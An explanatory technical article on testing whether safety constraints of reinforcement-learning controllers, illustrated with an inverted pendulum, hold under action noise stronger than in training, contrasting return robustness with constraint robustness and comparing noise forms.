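# Testing whether a controller's safety constraints hold under stronger action noise than in training

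## Background: policies, forbidden states and noisy actions

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total score. Many systems that engineers would like to control this way have forbidden states, which they must never enter. For example, a walking robot must not fall over, and a drone must not hit a wall. A controller that avoids these states in a simulator with little or no noise may still reach them on a real machine, where the motors do not follow its commands exactly. A noise test checks for this by adding random errors to the commands, larger than any the controller met in training, and counting how often the system enters a forbidden state.

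The inverted pendulum is about the simplest system that has the whole problem. A rigid rod stands on a pivot, a motor at the pivot can push it either way, and the rod must not tip past 90 degrees. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) ran a noise test on this pendulum in *Viability of Future Actions*. They adapted the pendulum from Pendulum-v1, a standard simulator in the Gymnasium library, documented on Farama's *Pendulum* page.

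### The pendulum as a control problem

The *state* of a system is whatever one needs to know now to predict what happens next. For the pendulum that means two numbers, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. The *action* is the torque u that the motor applies, anywhere between −2 and 2. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Moens, in *Pendulum*, writes them out for a simulator modelled on Pendulum-v1. With that simulator's constants (gravity 10, length and mass 1, a time step of 0.05 seconds) they come to

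$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.05\,(15\sin\theta_t + 3u_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.05\,\omega_{t+1}.$$

The term 15 sin θ is the effect of gravity pulling the rod over. The term 3u is the effect of the motor and can never exceed 6 in size.

A *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training searches for a good one. The *reward* r is the score for a single step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

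$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Massiani and colleagues used 0.99 for the pendulum, so a reward 100 steps (five seconds) ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The standard Pendulum-v1 reward is highest when the rod is upright and still, which is also its safest position, so a policy trained to maximize this reward becomes safe more or less by accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (2020) compared a constrained pendulum controller with an ordinary one and found that the ordinary one also ended up respecting the angle limit, because the reward alone drove the angle towards zero. Massiani and colleagues removed this coincidence by using the reward −(θ − 40°)², which increases as the rod leans further towards 40 degrees, with a separate penalty if it tips over. The rod starts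 each episode upright, and the episode lasts 200 steps unless the rod falls first.

### When a fall becomes certain

The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter, here every state with an angle of 90 degrees or more. The *safety constraint* is to stay out of it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that forbidding only the actions that lead straight into the failure set is not enough, because the system may reach a state from which every available action leads to failure a little later.

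For the pendulum, we can calculate where this happens. The motor can hold the rod still only if it can cancel gravity, which requires 15 sin θ to be at most 6, so the limit is about 23.6 degrees. If the rod starts at rest at 25 degrees and the motor pushes back with full torque, gravity is still slightly stronger and the rod falls, slowly at first. It takes more than a second to pass 90 degrees, and until then it is outside the failure set even though no action can save it. The 40-degree target is also past the limit, so no policy can hold the rod there.

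Whether the motor can recover the rod depends on the rod's speed as well as its angle. In a simulation of the equations above, a rod that swings through the upright position at 1.7 radians per second just recovers if the motor opposes it at full torque from the first step, turning back at about 20 degrees. At 1.75 radians per second, it passes the balance angle and falls despite the same torque.

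The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. Outside the kernel, the system fails within finite time whatever the controller does. A *viable action* is one that keeps the system inside the kernel. When the pendulum is upright and at rest, every torque from −2 to 2 is viable, since the controller can easily correct even a full push the wrong way on the next step. When it is at rest at 23 degrees, only torques between about −1.73 and −2 are viable, roughly 7% of the motor's range.

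*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) has an even smaller example, a spaceship hovering over ground where gravity grows stronger near the surface. Of its five states, one is the crash and three are viable. In the fifth, the ship is still flying, but neither of its two thruster levels can prevent an eventual crash. In one of the viable states, only one action avoids crashing eventually, and the paper proposes measuring a state's safety by its number of viable actions.

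The kernel depends on the motor as well as on the failure set. *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints* (2024) studies a pendulum with a limit of 60 degrees. Its motor can hold the rod still at any permitted angle, so within that limit failure can be unavoidable only if the rod is already moving. The vertex-network pendulum follows the same equations as above with a torque limit of 15, which is three times the maximum torque from gravity. Results on one pendulum are therefore weak evidence about another unless the torque limits match.

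A controller trained by trial and error usually doesn't know the kernel, so it has to learn the boundary from its failures. Methods for computing the kernel exist, but according to Heim and colleagues they need an accurate model of the dynamics and scale badly to many kinds of system.

### Three ways to state the requirement

"Safe" has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to read a result under the wrong one.

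The strictest requirement, used in both papers by Massiani and colleagues, is that the system never enters the failure set. In the 2025 paper, a policy is safe if, from every state in the viability kernel, it avoids the failure set with probability 1 at all times.

A weaker requirement is that the system enters the failure set during an episode with probability at most δ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a joint chance constraint. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to define the viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy keeps the system out of failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. T is finite because the paper allows unbounded random disturbances, which rule out guarantees for all time.

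The third requirement concerns an average. Each step carries a cost c, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget ξ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \xi.$$

A decision problem with such a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*. This is one of the most popular formulations because, according to Wachi and colleagues, the cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so an algorithm can optimise a weighted sum of the two.

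Let the cost be 1 for each step spent in the failure set and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The probability of ever failing is then at most the expected cost, so a budget of 0.05 guarantees a failure probability of at most 5%. However, a failure probability of at most 5% does not guarantee an expected cost of at most 0.05. A policy that fails in one episode out of a hundred, and then spends a hundred steps in the failure set, has an expected cost of 1, the same as a policy that spends one step there in every episode. If the episode ends at the first failure, as it does for the pendulum, the cost is either 0 or 1 and the expected cost equals the failure probability.

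Discounting makes a policy that fails late look safer than it is. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 150 adds only 0.22 to the total cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the size of this error for a cost designed to enforce a probability cap. Without discounting, any policy that stays within the cost budget respects the cap, though some policies that respect the cap exceed the budget. With discounting, a policy within the budget can violate the cap, but the possible violation shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

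If the cost is positive whenever the system is in the failure set, a budget of zero means that the system must never go there, which recovers the strict requirement. A budget above zero can allow some failures. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, object that an expected cost describes safety only in aggregate and does not directly show whether the present action is pushing the system towards a failure it cannot avoid. For example, the cost so far for the pendulum at 25 degrees is zero, even if no action can now keep it out of the failure set.

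A noise test that counts failed episodes estimates the probability of failure, whichever requirement the designers had in mind. A hundred episodes without a failure are good evidence that failure is rare, but they cannot establish that it never happens.

### Noise on the actions

*Action noise* is a disturbance that makes the executed action differ from the one the policy chose. In the simplest version the tester draws a random number w at each step and adds it to the command:

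$$\tilde{u}_t = u_t + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon).$$

The noise is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε, where ε is the *noise strength*. Noise is stronger than in training when ε is larger in the test than it was in training. Massiani and colleagues trained their controllers without action noise, so any positive ε in the test is stronger than in training.

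Such noise can push the rod out of the viability kernel. A rod at rest at 23 degrees needs a torque of −1.95 to stay still. If the noise adds 0.5 on one step, the motor delivers −1.45 and the rod starts moving outwards at 0.075 radians per second. Even full torque on every later step can't then keep it out of the forbidden states. The same error moves an upright rod by about a fifth of a degree and leaves nearly the whole range of torques viable. Both rods started inside the kernel, and without noise a policy could have kept either of them there forever.

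Many policies also choose their actions at random during training in order to explore. This randomness does not count as action noise, because it is part of the policy and the motor still executes the action that the policy drew. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a controller that explores widely also carries out many bad actions during training. It still matters for interpreting the 2025 experiments, which trained random policies without action noise.

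### Entropy, temperature and the mode

The amount of randomness in a policy has a standard measure, its *entropy*. In a state x where the policy π gives action a the probability π(a | x), the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\ln \pi(a \mid x).$$

A policy's entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and reaches its maximum, ln n, if the policy is equally likely to pick any of n actions.

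Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return. The *entropy-regularized objective* adds a bonus for randomness:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x_t))\right].$$

The weight α is the *temperature*. Setting α = 0 removes the bonus and leaves the ordinary objective. The bonus covers the entropy of both present and future states, so a policy can gain by steering towards states where random actions do little harm. Massiani and colleagues argue that this incentive keeps a policy away from its constraints.

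When the number of actions is finite, the solution has an explicit form, the *softmax* policy:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp(q(x,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(q(x,b)/\alpha)}.$$

Here q(x, a), the soft Q-value, is the reward for taking action a now plus the best discounted total of return and entropy bonus obtainable afterwards. Suppose that a leaning pendulum has two options, pushing back with q = −2 and letting go with q = −3. At α = 0.1 the policy pushes back 99.995% of the time. At α = 1 the figure is 73%, and at α = 10 it is 52%, close to a coin toss. (This holds the q-values fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In reality they contain the entropy bonus and change with α too, which is how the temperature can alter the preferred action and not just the spread around it.)

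The softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. Unless the environment blocks the unviable actions, the policy will occasionally pick one, so it cannot meet the strict requirement of never failing. The *mode* of a policy is the deterministic policy that always takes the most probable action. In the example, it pushes back every time at all three temperatures. Massiani and colleagues tested the mode, which they note engineers often deploy after training.

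A motor torque can take any value in a range, so a computer cannot list every option and apply the formula. The standard algorithm here is *soft actor-critic*, or SAC. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe its aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". SAC trains two kinds of neural network together. The critic estimates the soft Q-values from stored experience. The actor represents the policy, typically as a bell curve over actions, and each update moves that curve towards the softmax of the critic's current estimates. The 2018 version can also adjust the temperature during training to hold the average entropy near a chosen target. Massiani and colleagues left that feature off and trained separate controllers at fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, because they wanted to measure the temperature's effect.

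## Deciding what must be robust: the constraint or the return

When conditions change, a controller may still earn a high return, or it may still keep the system out of the failure set. Researchers call both "robustness", but a controller can have either one without the other, so anyone planning a noise test has to decide which should hold under the noise.

### Two conditions on the same runs

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of dynamics that a test might use, such as the pendulum's equations with torque noise of any strength up to ε. A policy π has *return robustness* at level g if its expected return is at least g under all of them:

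$$\min_{\tilde p \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \ge g.$$

(Some papers let the rewards change as well as the dynamics.) The policy has *safety robustness* if, under all of these dynamics, the system stays out of the failure set $\mathcal{X}_C$ for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\min_{\tilde p \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{P}_{\tilde p,\pi}\big(x_t \notin \mathcal{X}_C \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

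Setting δ = 0 gives the strict requirement that the system never fails.

Return robustness concerns an average over runs, so good runs can make up for bad ones. Safety robustness depends only on whether each run fails, regardless of how much reward it collected beforehand. Because the safety condition does not include the reward and the return condition does not include the failure set, any link between them depends on how the particular reward function treats failure.

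Three invented policies, F, S and T, never fail without noise. Under noise, F still earns 100 in most runs but fails and loses everything in 5% of runs. S is more cautious. It usually earns 80 but fails and loses everything in 0.1% of runs. T freezes at the first disturbance, so it never fails but earns nothing.

| Policy | Return without noise | Expected return under noise | Runs that fail under noise |
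|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| S | 80 | 79.9 | 0.1% |
| T | 60 | 0 | 0% |

If the requirement is an expected return of at least 90, only F passes. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 1%, only S and T pass. F is therefore robust in return but not in safety, and T is the opposite. An engineer who chose by expected return under noise would pick F, which fails 50 times as often as S.

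Comparing each policy with its own noise-free return separates S from F here because a failure wipes out the whole return. S keeps 99.9% of its return and F only 95%. If a failure took only 10 points off F's return, F would keep 99.5% and still fail in one run out of twenty.

### When a high return limits the chance of failure

Suppose that no run can earn more than $G_{\max}$, and that every failing run earns at most $G_{\max} - L$. L is then the least that a failure can cost, measured from the best possible run. If the policy fails with probability q, its expected return is at most

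$$(1-q)\,G_{\max} + q\,(G_{\max}-L) = G_{\max} - qL.$$

When L is positive, rearranging gives a limit on the probability of failure:

$$q \le \frac{G_{\max} - \text{expected return}}{L}.$$

For F, with $G_{\max}$ and L both equal to 100, the limit is 5%, which is exactly right. For S, the same values give a limit of about 20%, roughly 200 times the true figure. The formula doesn't distinguish between S earning less than 100 because it fails and because it works slowly, so the limit has to cover the worst case. For T the limit is 100%, although T never fails.

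How much the expected return tells us about the failure rate depends mostly on L, the amount by which a failure lowers the return. Suppose the best run has a return of 100 and a failure lowers it by only 10. A policy that fails in every run can then still have a return of 90, and we would need an expected return of at least 99.9 to show that at most 1% of runs fail. If a failure lowers the return by 1,000 instead, an expected return of 90 is enough to show this. Return robustness usually means that the return drops by no more than some tolerable amount, which allows many failures unless each one lowers the return a lot. This is one reason engineers subtract a failure penalty from the reward.

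L can also be smaller than it looks, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes late in the episode. L can even be zero. If every step earns −1 and a fall ends the episode, a run that falls at step 10 earns −10, while a safe run of 200 steps earns −200. The best possible run is then a failure, so the formula gives no limit, and maximising return favours falling early.

In some tasks, a policy can earn a higher return by violating the constraint. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call such tasks "tempting". They prove that any policy with a higher return than the best constraint-satisfying policy must violate the constraint, which follows directly from the definition of "best". In a tempting task, a return above that level therefore proves that the controller is unsafe.

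*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots that earn more reward by moving faster but have a speed limit. On a hopping robot, the training method with the most violations also collected higher rewards, which the paper attributes to its disregard for the limit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, neither falling over nor speeding ends the episode, so a policy can collect a high return and many violations in the same run.

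### A proven guarantee for the return

The controllers in Massiani and colleagues' noise test were trained with entropy-regularized learning, also called maximum entropy RL. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a theorem about the robustness of the return under this kind of learning. The paper treats robustness as a game in which the designer picks a policy, and then an adversary who knows the policy changes the rewards or the dynamics, within set limits, to make the expected return as low as possible. The analysis sets the temperature to 1 and uses episodes of T steps without discounting.

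In the theorem on rewards, the adversary may replace the reward r with any $\tilde r$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\ln\int \exp\big(r(x_t,a)-\tilde r(x_t,a)\big)\,da\Big]\le \kappa,$$

where κ is the adversary's budget. The exponential makes deep cuts in the reward expensive. The worst return that the adversary can inflict equals the entropy-regularized objective for the original reward, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. A policy that maximises this objective therefore also does best against the adversary.

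One example has a single decision between two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. If the budget is zero, the adversary can't lower either reward. It has to add bonuses $u_1$ and $u_2$ with $e^{-u_1}+e^{-u_2}\le 1$, and it helps the policy least by putting the larger bonus on the action the policy takes less often. If the policy always takes the better action, nearly all of the bonus can go on the other one, and the policy earns barely more than 2. The softmax policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary's best response is then to add 0.31 to the better action's reward and 1.31 to the other's, so the policy earns 2.31 whichever action it takes.

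The theorem on dynamics has a complication. To keep a reward r high under changed dynamics, the designer has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(x_t,a_t,x_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{T}\ln r(x_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t).$$

The logarithm magnifies differences between small rewards and shrinks differences between large ones. A drop from 1 to 0.01 lowers ln r by 4.6, while a drop from 101 to 100 lowers it by only 0.01. The entropy term rewards the policy for visiting states where the next state is hard to predict. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can ignore it. Otherwise, the designer needs a model of the dynamics to compute it. Eysenbach and Levine stress that training on r itself does not give the guarantee for r.

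The proof starts from the logarithm of the expected return under the changed dynamics $\tilde p$, which is why every reward has to be positive. It rewrites that expectation as an average over the training dynamics p, weighting each run by how much more or less likely it is under $\tilde p$. It then uses twice the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives

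$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \;\ge\; \ln T + \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t \ln r_t \;-\; \sum_t \ln\frac{p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)}{\tilde p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

The last sum is what the change of dynamics costs. It is large if the new dynamics make the transitions that were common in training rare. The adversary's budget limits a closely related quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \ln \iint \frac{p(x'\mid x_t,a')}{\tilde p(x'\mid x_t,a')}\,da'\,dx'\Big] \le \kappa,$$

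and finding the worst dynamics within this budget produces the policy's entropy. The final bound is

$$\min_{\tilde p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \;\ge\; T\,\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)-\kappa\big),$$

where J is the entropy-regularized objective under the training dynamics with the pessimistic reward.

The published theorem leaves out the −κ because its proof drops this constant when it replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty. A small example shows that the constant is needed. It has one step, one possible next state, and three equally likely actions that each give a reward of 1. The return is 1 whatever the adversary does to the dynamics, or 2.1 with the entropy bonus included, but the published formula gives a lower bound of 3. With κ = ln 3, the smallest budget that allows any dynamics at all here, the corrected formula gives exactly 1. The qualitative conclusion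 still holds, because for a fixed budget the constant doesn't change which policy has the best bound, but the omission matters to anyone who wants to compute a number from the theorem.

Eysenbach and Levine also show that, when the number of actions is finite, the budget in their theorem is at least as large as the policy's total expected entropy over the episode. From this they infer that a higher temperature protects against larger changes in the dynamics.

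### What the bound implies about a constraint

The theorem gives a lower bound on an expected return. To learn about failures, we have to substitute that bound into the formula for q.

In the most favourable case, a pendulum controller earns 1 per step for 200 steps if the rod stays up and almost nothing if it falls. The designer trains it with uniform torque noise, and the rod never falls in training. If a tester then doubles the noise strength, each next state that the controller met in training becomes half as likely. The dynamics therefore change by ln 2 per step in the theorem's measure, and the guaranteed expected return is at most 200 × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. The resulting upper limit on the failure probability is practically 100%. Even if the noise is only 1% stronger, the guaranteed return is at most about 27 out of 200, and the limit on the failure probability is no better than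 86%. The rod may never fall at either noise level, but the theorem is too weak to show it because the reduction in the guaranteed return compounds over the steps of an episode.

If the designer trains without noise, as Massiani and colleagues did, the theorem does not apply to the pendulum, because it assumes that the entropy of the next state is finite. In a noise-free simulator with continuous states, the next state is certain, so this entropy is minus infinity.

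A designer can penalize failure despite the requirement of positive rewards by adding a constant to every reward. Eysenbach and Levine add such a constant in one experiment on single-step choices. But the constant does not make the bound more useful for safety. If a safe run earns 100 and a failing run −900, adding 900 to both gives 1,000 and 0. If the theorem then guarantees 90% of the maximum return, the failure probability is at most 10%. With a much larger penalty, so that a failing run earns −9,900, the designer has to add 9,900, which gives 10,000 and 0. A 90% guarantee still allows a failure probability of up to 10%. The maximum return grows with the penalty, so guaranteeing a fixed proportion of it does not lower the limit on failure probability. Adding a constant to each step's reward also gives the controller an incentive to make the episode longer, which changes the task if a failure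 ends the episode.

Alternatively, the designer could set the reward close to zero at failure. The logarithm of 0.000001 is −13.8, so the pessimistic reward can penalize failure as heavily as the designer likes. This may well be a good way to train a cautious policy. But under the original reward, a failing run still loses at most the whole return, so the designer needs a guaranteed return of 99% of the maximum to show that at most 1% of runs fail.

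The two kinds of robustness coincide in one case. If a whole run earns 1 when it never enters the failure set and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of staying safe. This reward does not measure task performance, and T gets a perfect score.

### What the experiments on return measured

Eysenbach and Levine tested their prediction on several simulated tasks, and the results were much better than the bound would suggest. On benchmark tasks where the robot's masses differed from those in training, entropy-regularized learning with a high temperature did at least as well as two methods that use an adversary during training to build robustness.

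In another task, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the test added an obstacle made of three blocks, each 3 cm wide. A policy trained without a significant entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The entropy-regularized policy had learned many routes and often got around it. Another test instead displaced the puck in a random direction after 20 steps, and only the policy with the highest temperature could handle the larger displacements.

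They also trained a robot to insert a peg into a hole and then searched for the worst direction to move the hole. With small shifts, both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-regularized policy still succeeded that often, and with larger shifts neither did.

These are real gains in robustness, but the experiments measured reward or task completion, not entries into a failure set. The difference is important in the obstacle test. A policy that spreads its runs over many routes does better on average because some routes stay open, but if touching the obstacle were forbidden, each run that took a blocked route would be a failure. The random choice of route also helped, and deploying only the policy's mode removes that randomness, so the results don't necessarily carry over to a mode like the ones in the 2025 noise test.

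In one of their demonstrations, an agent crosses a plane and receives a large penalty for entering marked regions. The entropy-regularized policy acted almost deterministically near these regions and more randomly once it was past them, and it often got around an obstacle added at test time. An ordinary policy with random noise on its actions could also get around the obstacle, but only by entering the penalized regions. So in this example the entropy bonus helped with a constraint of sorts, which was imposed as a penalty in the reward.

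### Measuring both at once

Massiani and colleagues want the safety constraint to hold under stronger action noise than in training. They contrast this with Eysenbach and Levine's goal of keeping the return high, and call the two goals complementary because safety and optimality are generally separate concerns in optimal control. Their evidence for this robustness is experimental, and they have no theorem that bounds the failure probability under the stronger noise.

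Work at DeepMind made the same shift from return to constraint. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) trained policies for the worst case over several versions of a simulated robot, for example with different pole lengths, and compared average rewards on versions not used in training. A year later, in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) added a constraint and measured both return and safety. They measured safety by the *overshoot*, the amount by which the average cost over an episode exceeds its permitted threshold. Keeping average cost below a threshold is a weaker requirement than never entering a failure set. Their tests also changed the robot's body or joints rather than adding noise to its actions.

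They first took policies trained to respect a constraint in the normal simulator and tested them on increasingly altered robots. As the alterations grew, the return fell and the overshoot rose. They did not compare how much alteration it took for each to start worsening, so these tests alone don't show whether an engineer could use a falling return as a timely warning.

Their comparison of training methods is more informative. They trained policies for the worst-case return, the worst-case constraint, both, or neither, using two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The policies in the "neither" row still had to respect a constraint, but only in the normal simulator. The table gives averages over six tasks, on altered robots that were not used in training.

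| Worst case considered in training | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training for a robust constraint cut the overshoot by more than a third, while training for a robust return raised the return but barely reduced the overshoot. The thresholds were between 0.1 and 0.115 in five of the six tasks, so an overshoot of 0.18 is a serious violation. The differences in return are less certain than those in overshoot, because the standard deviations of the returns range from 57 to 93. With DMPO, training for a robust constraint alone raised the return nearly as much as training for a robust return did. I would not read much into a single comparison, but it suggests that the two aims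 need not conflict.

In one task, Mankowitz and colleagues shortened the thighs of a simulated walking robot that had a limit on how fast its joints could move. The DMPO policy trained for a robust return stayed within the limit on the normal robot but broke it on the altered ones. Both policies trained for a robust constraint stayed within the limit on the normal and altered robots, by a wide enough margin that the researchers suspect these policies were overly cautious.

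Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a controller can become unsafe without losing return. They had an adversary disturb the robot's observations within a small range, but left its actions alone. One task rewards a simulated car for driving fast between two boundaries and adds a cost for crossing them or speeding. Without disturbances, the car earned a return of 561 with a cost of 0.16. When the adversary chose disturbances to maximise the car's reward, the return rose to 625 and the cost rose to 184.

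The return can also fall while the cost barely rises. A drone trained with random observation errors had a return of 343 and zero cost when nothing disturbed it. Under a disturbance chosen to raise its cost, its return fell to 265 while its cost rose only to 0.04. Another attack, designed in earlier work to reduce reward, did so quite well but largely failed to raise the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss of reward may have kept the robots away from the risky regions. Searching for the disturbance that most reduces the return can therefore miss the most dangerous ones.

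They also tried a defence that other researchers had developed to protect the return. With it, a four-legged robot's return was 700 undisturbed and 724 under the reward-maximising attack, but the attack raised its cost from 0.7 to 123. Training against attacks aimed at the constraint kept the same robot's cost between about 1 and 5, though its undisturbed return was lower, at roughly 600.

The worst case for the return and the worst case for the constraint can require opposite changes to the dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which the return comes from time spent in one state and the constraint requires enough time in the other. Dynamics that keep the system in the first state are best for the return and worst for the constraint, so the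 paper's formulation takes the worst case separately for each.

They also trained policies on a small grid where every move goes as intended, and then considered a version where moves sometimes slip. The short route to the target passes close to forbidden squares, and a longer one keeps clear of them. A constrained method that ignored possible changes in the dynamics learned the short route, which is safe without slips, while their own method learned the longer route.

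Work from 2026 still measures or models the constraint and the return separately. *TCRL* (2026), which deals with observation errors that are correlated over time, estimates the worst-case safety cost in each state separately from its reward-based defence. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any point in a run, which is closer to requiring that a violation never happens than a limit on the average cost is. On HalfCheetah with disturbed dynamics, its policy stayed under the limit and earned the highest reward of the methods compared. However, the disturbance had a strength of 2.0 in training and 1.5 in the test, so the result does not show what happens when the disturbance is stronger than in training.

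A noise test needs a definite limit on failures, stated in advance, such as "at most 1% of runs". The results should still include the return, because T would rank first on failures alone. This matters in practice because some of the policies learned to stand still when Massiani and colleagues trained a hopping robot at higher temperatures.

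## Choosing the noise and its strength

A limit such as "at most 1% of runs may fail" is incomplete until the tester specifies the noise in those runs. A controller can pass with small independent errors and fail under a steady push of the same average size.

### Forms of noise

In the table, u is the commanded action, v is some other action, and $u_{\max}$ is the largest command the actuator accepts (2 for the pendulum). The last column gives the standard deviation of the error, which is the executed action minus the commanded one. For replacement and blending, this value is for a command of zero and v drawn uniformly from the actuator's range.

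| Form | Executed action | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $u_t + w_t$, with $w_t \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ | $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$ |
| Gaussian | $u_t + w_t$, with $w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | $\sigma$ |
| Replacement | $v_t$ with probability β, otherwise $u_t$ | $u_{\max}\sqrt{\beta/3}$ |
| Blending | $(1-\beta)u_t + \beta v_t$ | $\beta u_{\max}/\sqrt{3}$ |
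| Correlated | $u_t + w_t$, with $w_{t+1} = \rho w_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\xi_t$ and $\xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | $\sigma$ |
| Single pushes | $u_t + b$ or $u_t - b$ with total probability p, otherwise $u_t$ | $b\sqrt{p}$ |

Uniform noise is bounded, so it is easy to compare with a guarantee that assumes bounded errors. Massiani and colleagues used it in their tests. Gaussian noise better imitates an error with many small causes, but it is unbounded. Uniform noise on [−ε, ε] with ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the comparable Gaussian noise has σ = 0.58, not σ = 1. This Gaussian noise still exceeds 1 in size on about one step in twelve.

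Replacement suits systems with discrete actions, such as "left" and "right", because numerical noise can't be added to them. It also imitates lost or garbled commands. For a zero command on the pendulum, replacement with β = 0.1 has the same standard deviation as uniform noise with ε = 0.63. But the uniform noise never changes the command by more than 0.63, while replacement leaves nine steps in ten untouched and changes the command by more than 1 on one step in twenty. Replacement may therefore be much more dangerous near the edge of the viability kernel, where a single large error can be fatal.

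Blending always produces a torque that the motor can deliver, because an average of two permitted torques is also permitted, but it weakens the controller's commands. With β = 0.1, a full command of −2 contributes only −1.8, and a random v adds an error of up to 0.2 in either direction. The test therefore combines uniform noise of strength 0.2 with a 10% reduction in the controller's torque, and a failure could come from either.

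Errors drawn independently at each step partly cancel over time, but real disturbances such as wind, friction or a miscalibrated motor often last longer than one step. Correlated noise represents such disturbances by carrying over a share ρ of the previous error. Setting ρ = 0 gives independent errors, and ρ = 1 gives a constant bias. The version in the table is a discrete form of the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*.

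On the pendulum, a torque error of w changes the angular velocity by 0.15w per step. Over one second (20 steps) without correction, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.58 typically change the velocity by 0.39 radians per second. A constant error of 0.58 changes it by 1.73 radians per second, which is about the highest velocity the motor can stop when the rod is upright.

How much the errors cancel out also depends on the control rate. If the simulator drew a new error every 0.01 seconds instead of every 0.05, the same noise would typically change the velocity by only 0.17 over a second. Two tests with the same ε are therefore comparable only if each error lasts for the same amount of time.

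Single pushes imitate a collision or a gust. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, compared them with constant torques on an inverted pendulum whose motor limit is also 2. A safety override could take over from the learned policy. A constant torque of 0.5 triggered the override on 89% of steps, and occasional pushes of 0.5 on 38%. All the episodes ended safely, so the higher figure indicates more reliance on the override, not more failures.

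The pushes arrived with probability 0.05 per control decision, and the controller set how long to wait between decisions. A controller that decides less often therefore receives fewer pushes per second, which makes the test easier. Specifying the rate of pushes per second avoids this.

No single kind of action noise can represent all the others. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied five kinds (uniform, Gaussian, constant bias, random flips and sudden spikes) to robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions. It measured task success, but a safety test would need to count failures under each kind. Action noise also doesn't represent sensor faults. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports 10,000 episodes per setting for a simulated robot that must reach a goal safely. The policy broke its safety limit in 10.6% of episodes without noise, 10.9% with uniform action noise at level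 0.05, and 24.7% with uniform noise of the same level on the state instead.

### Random noise or a worst case

A test with random noise estimates how often the controller fails under a stated distribution of errors. A worst-case test searches for the most damaging errors within a stated limit. It is suited to cases where the system must never fail or where someone might choose the disturbance deliberately.

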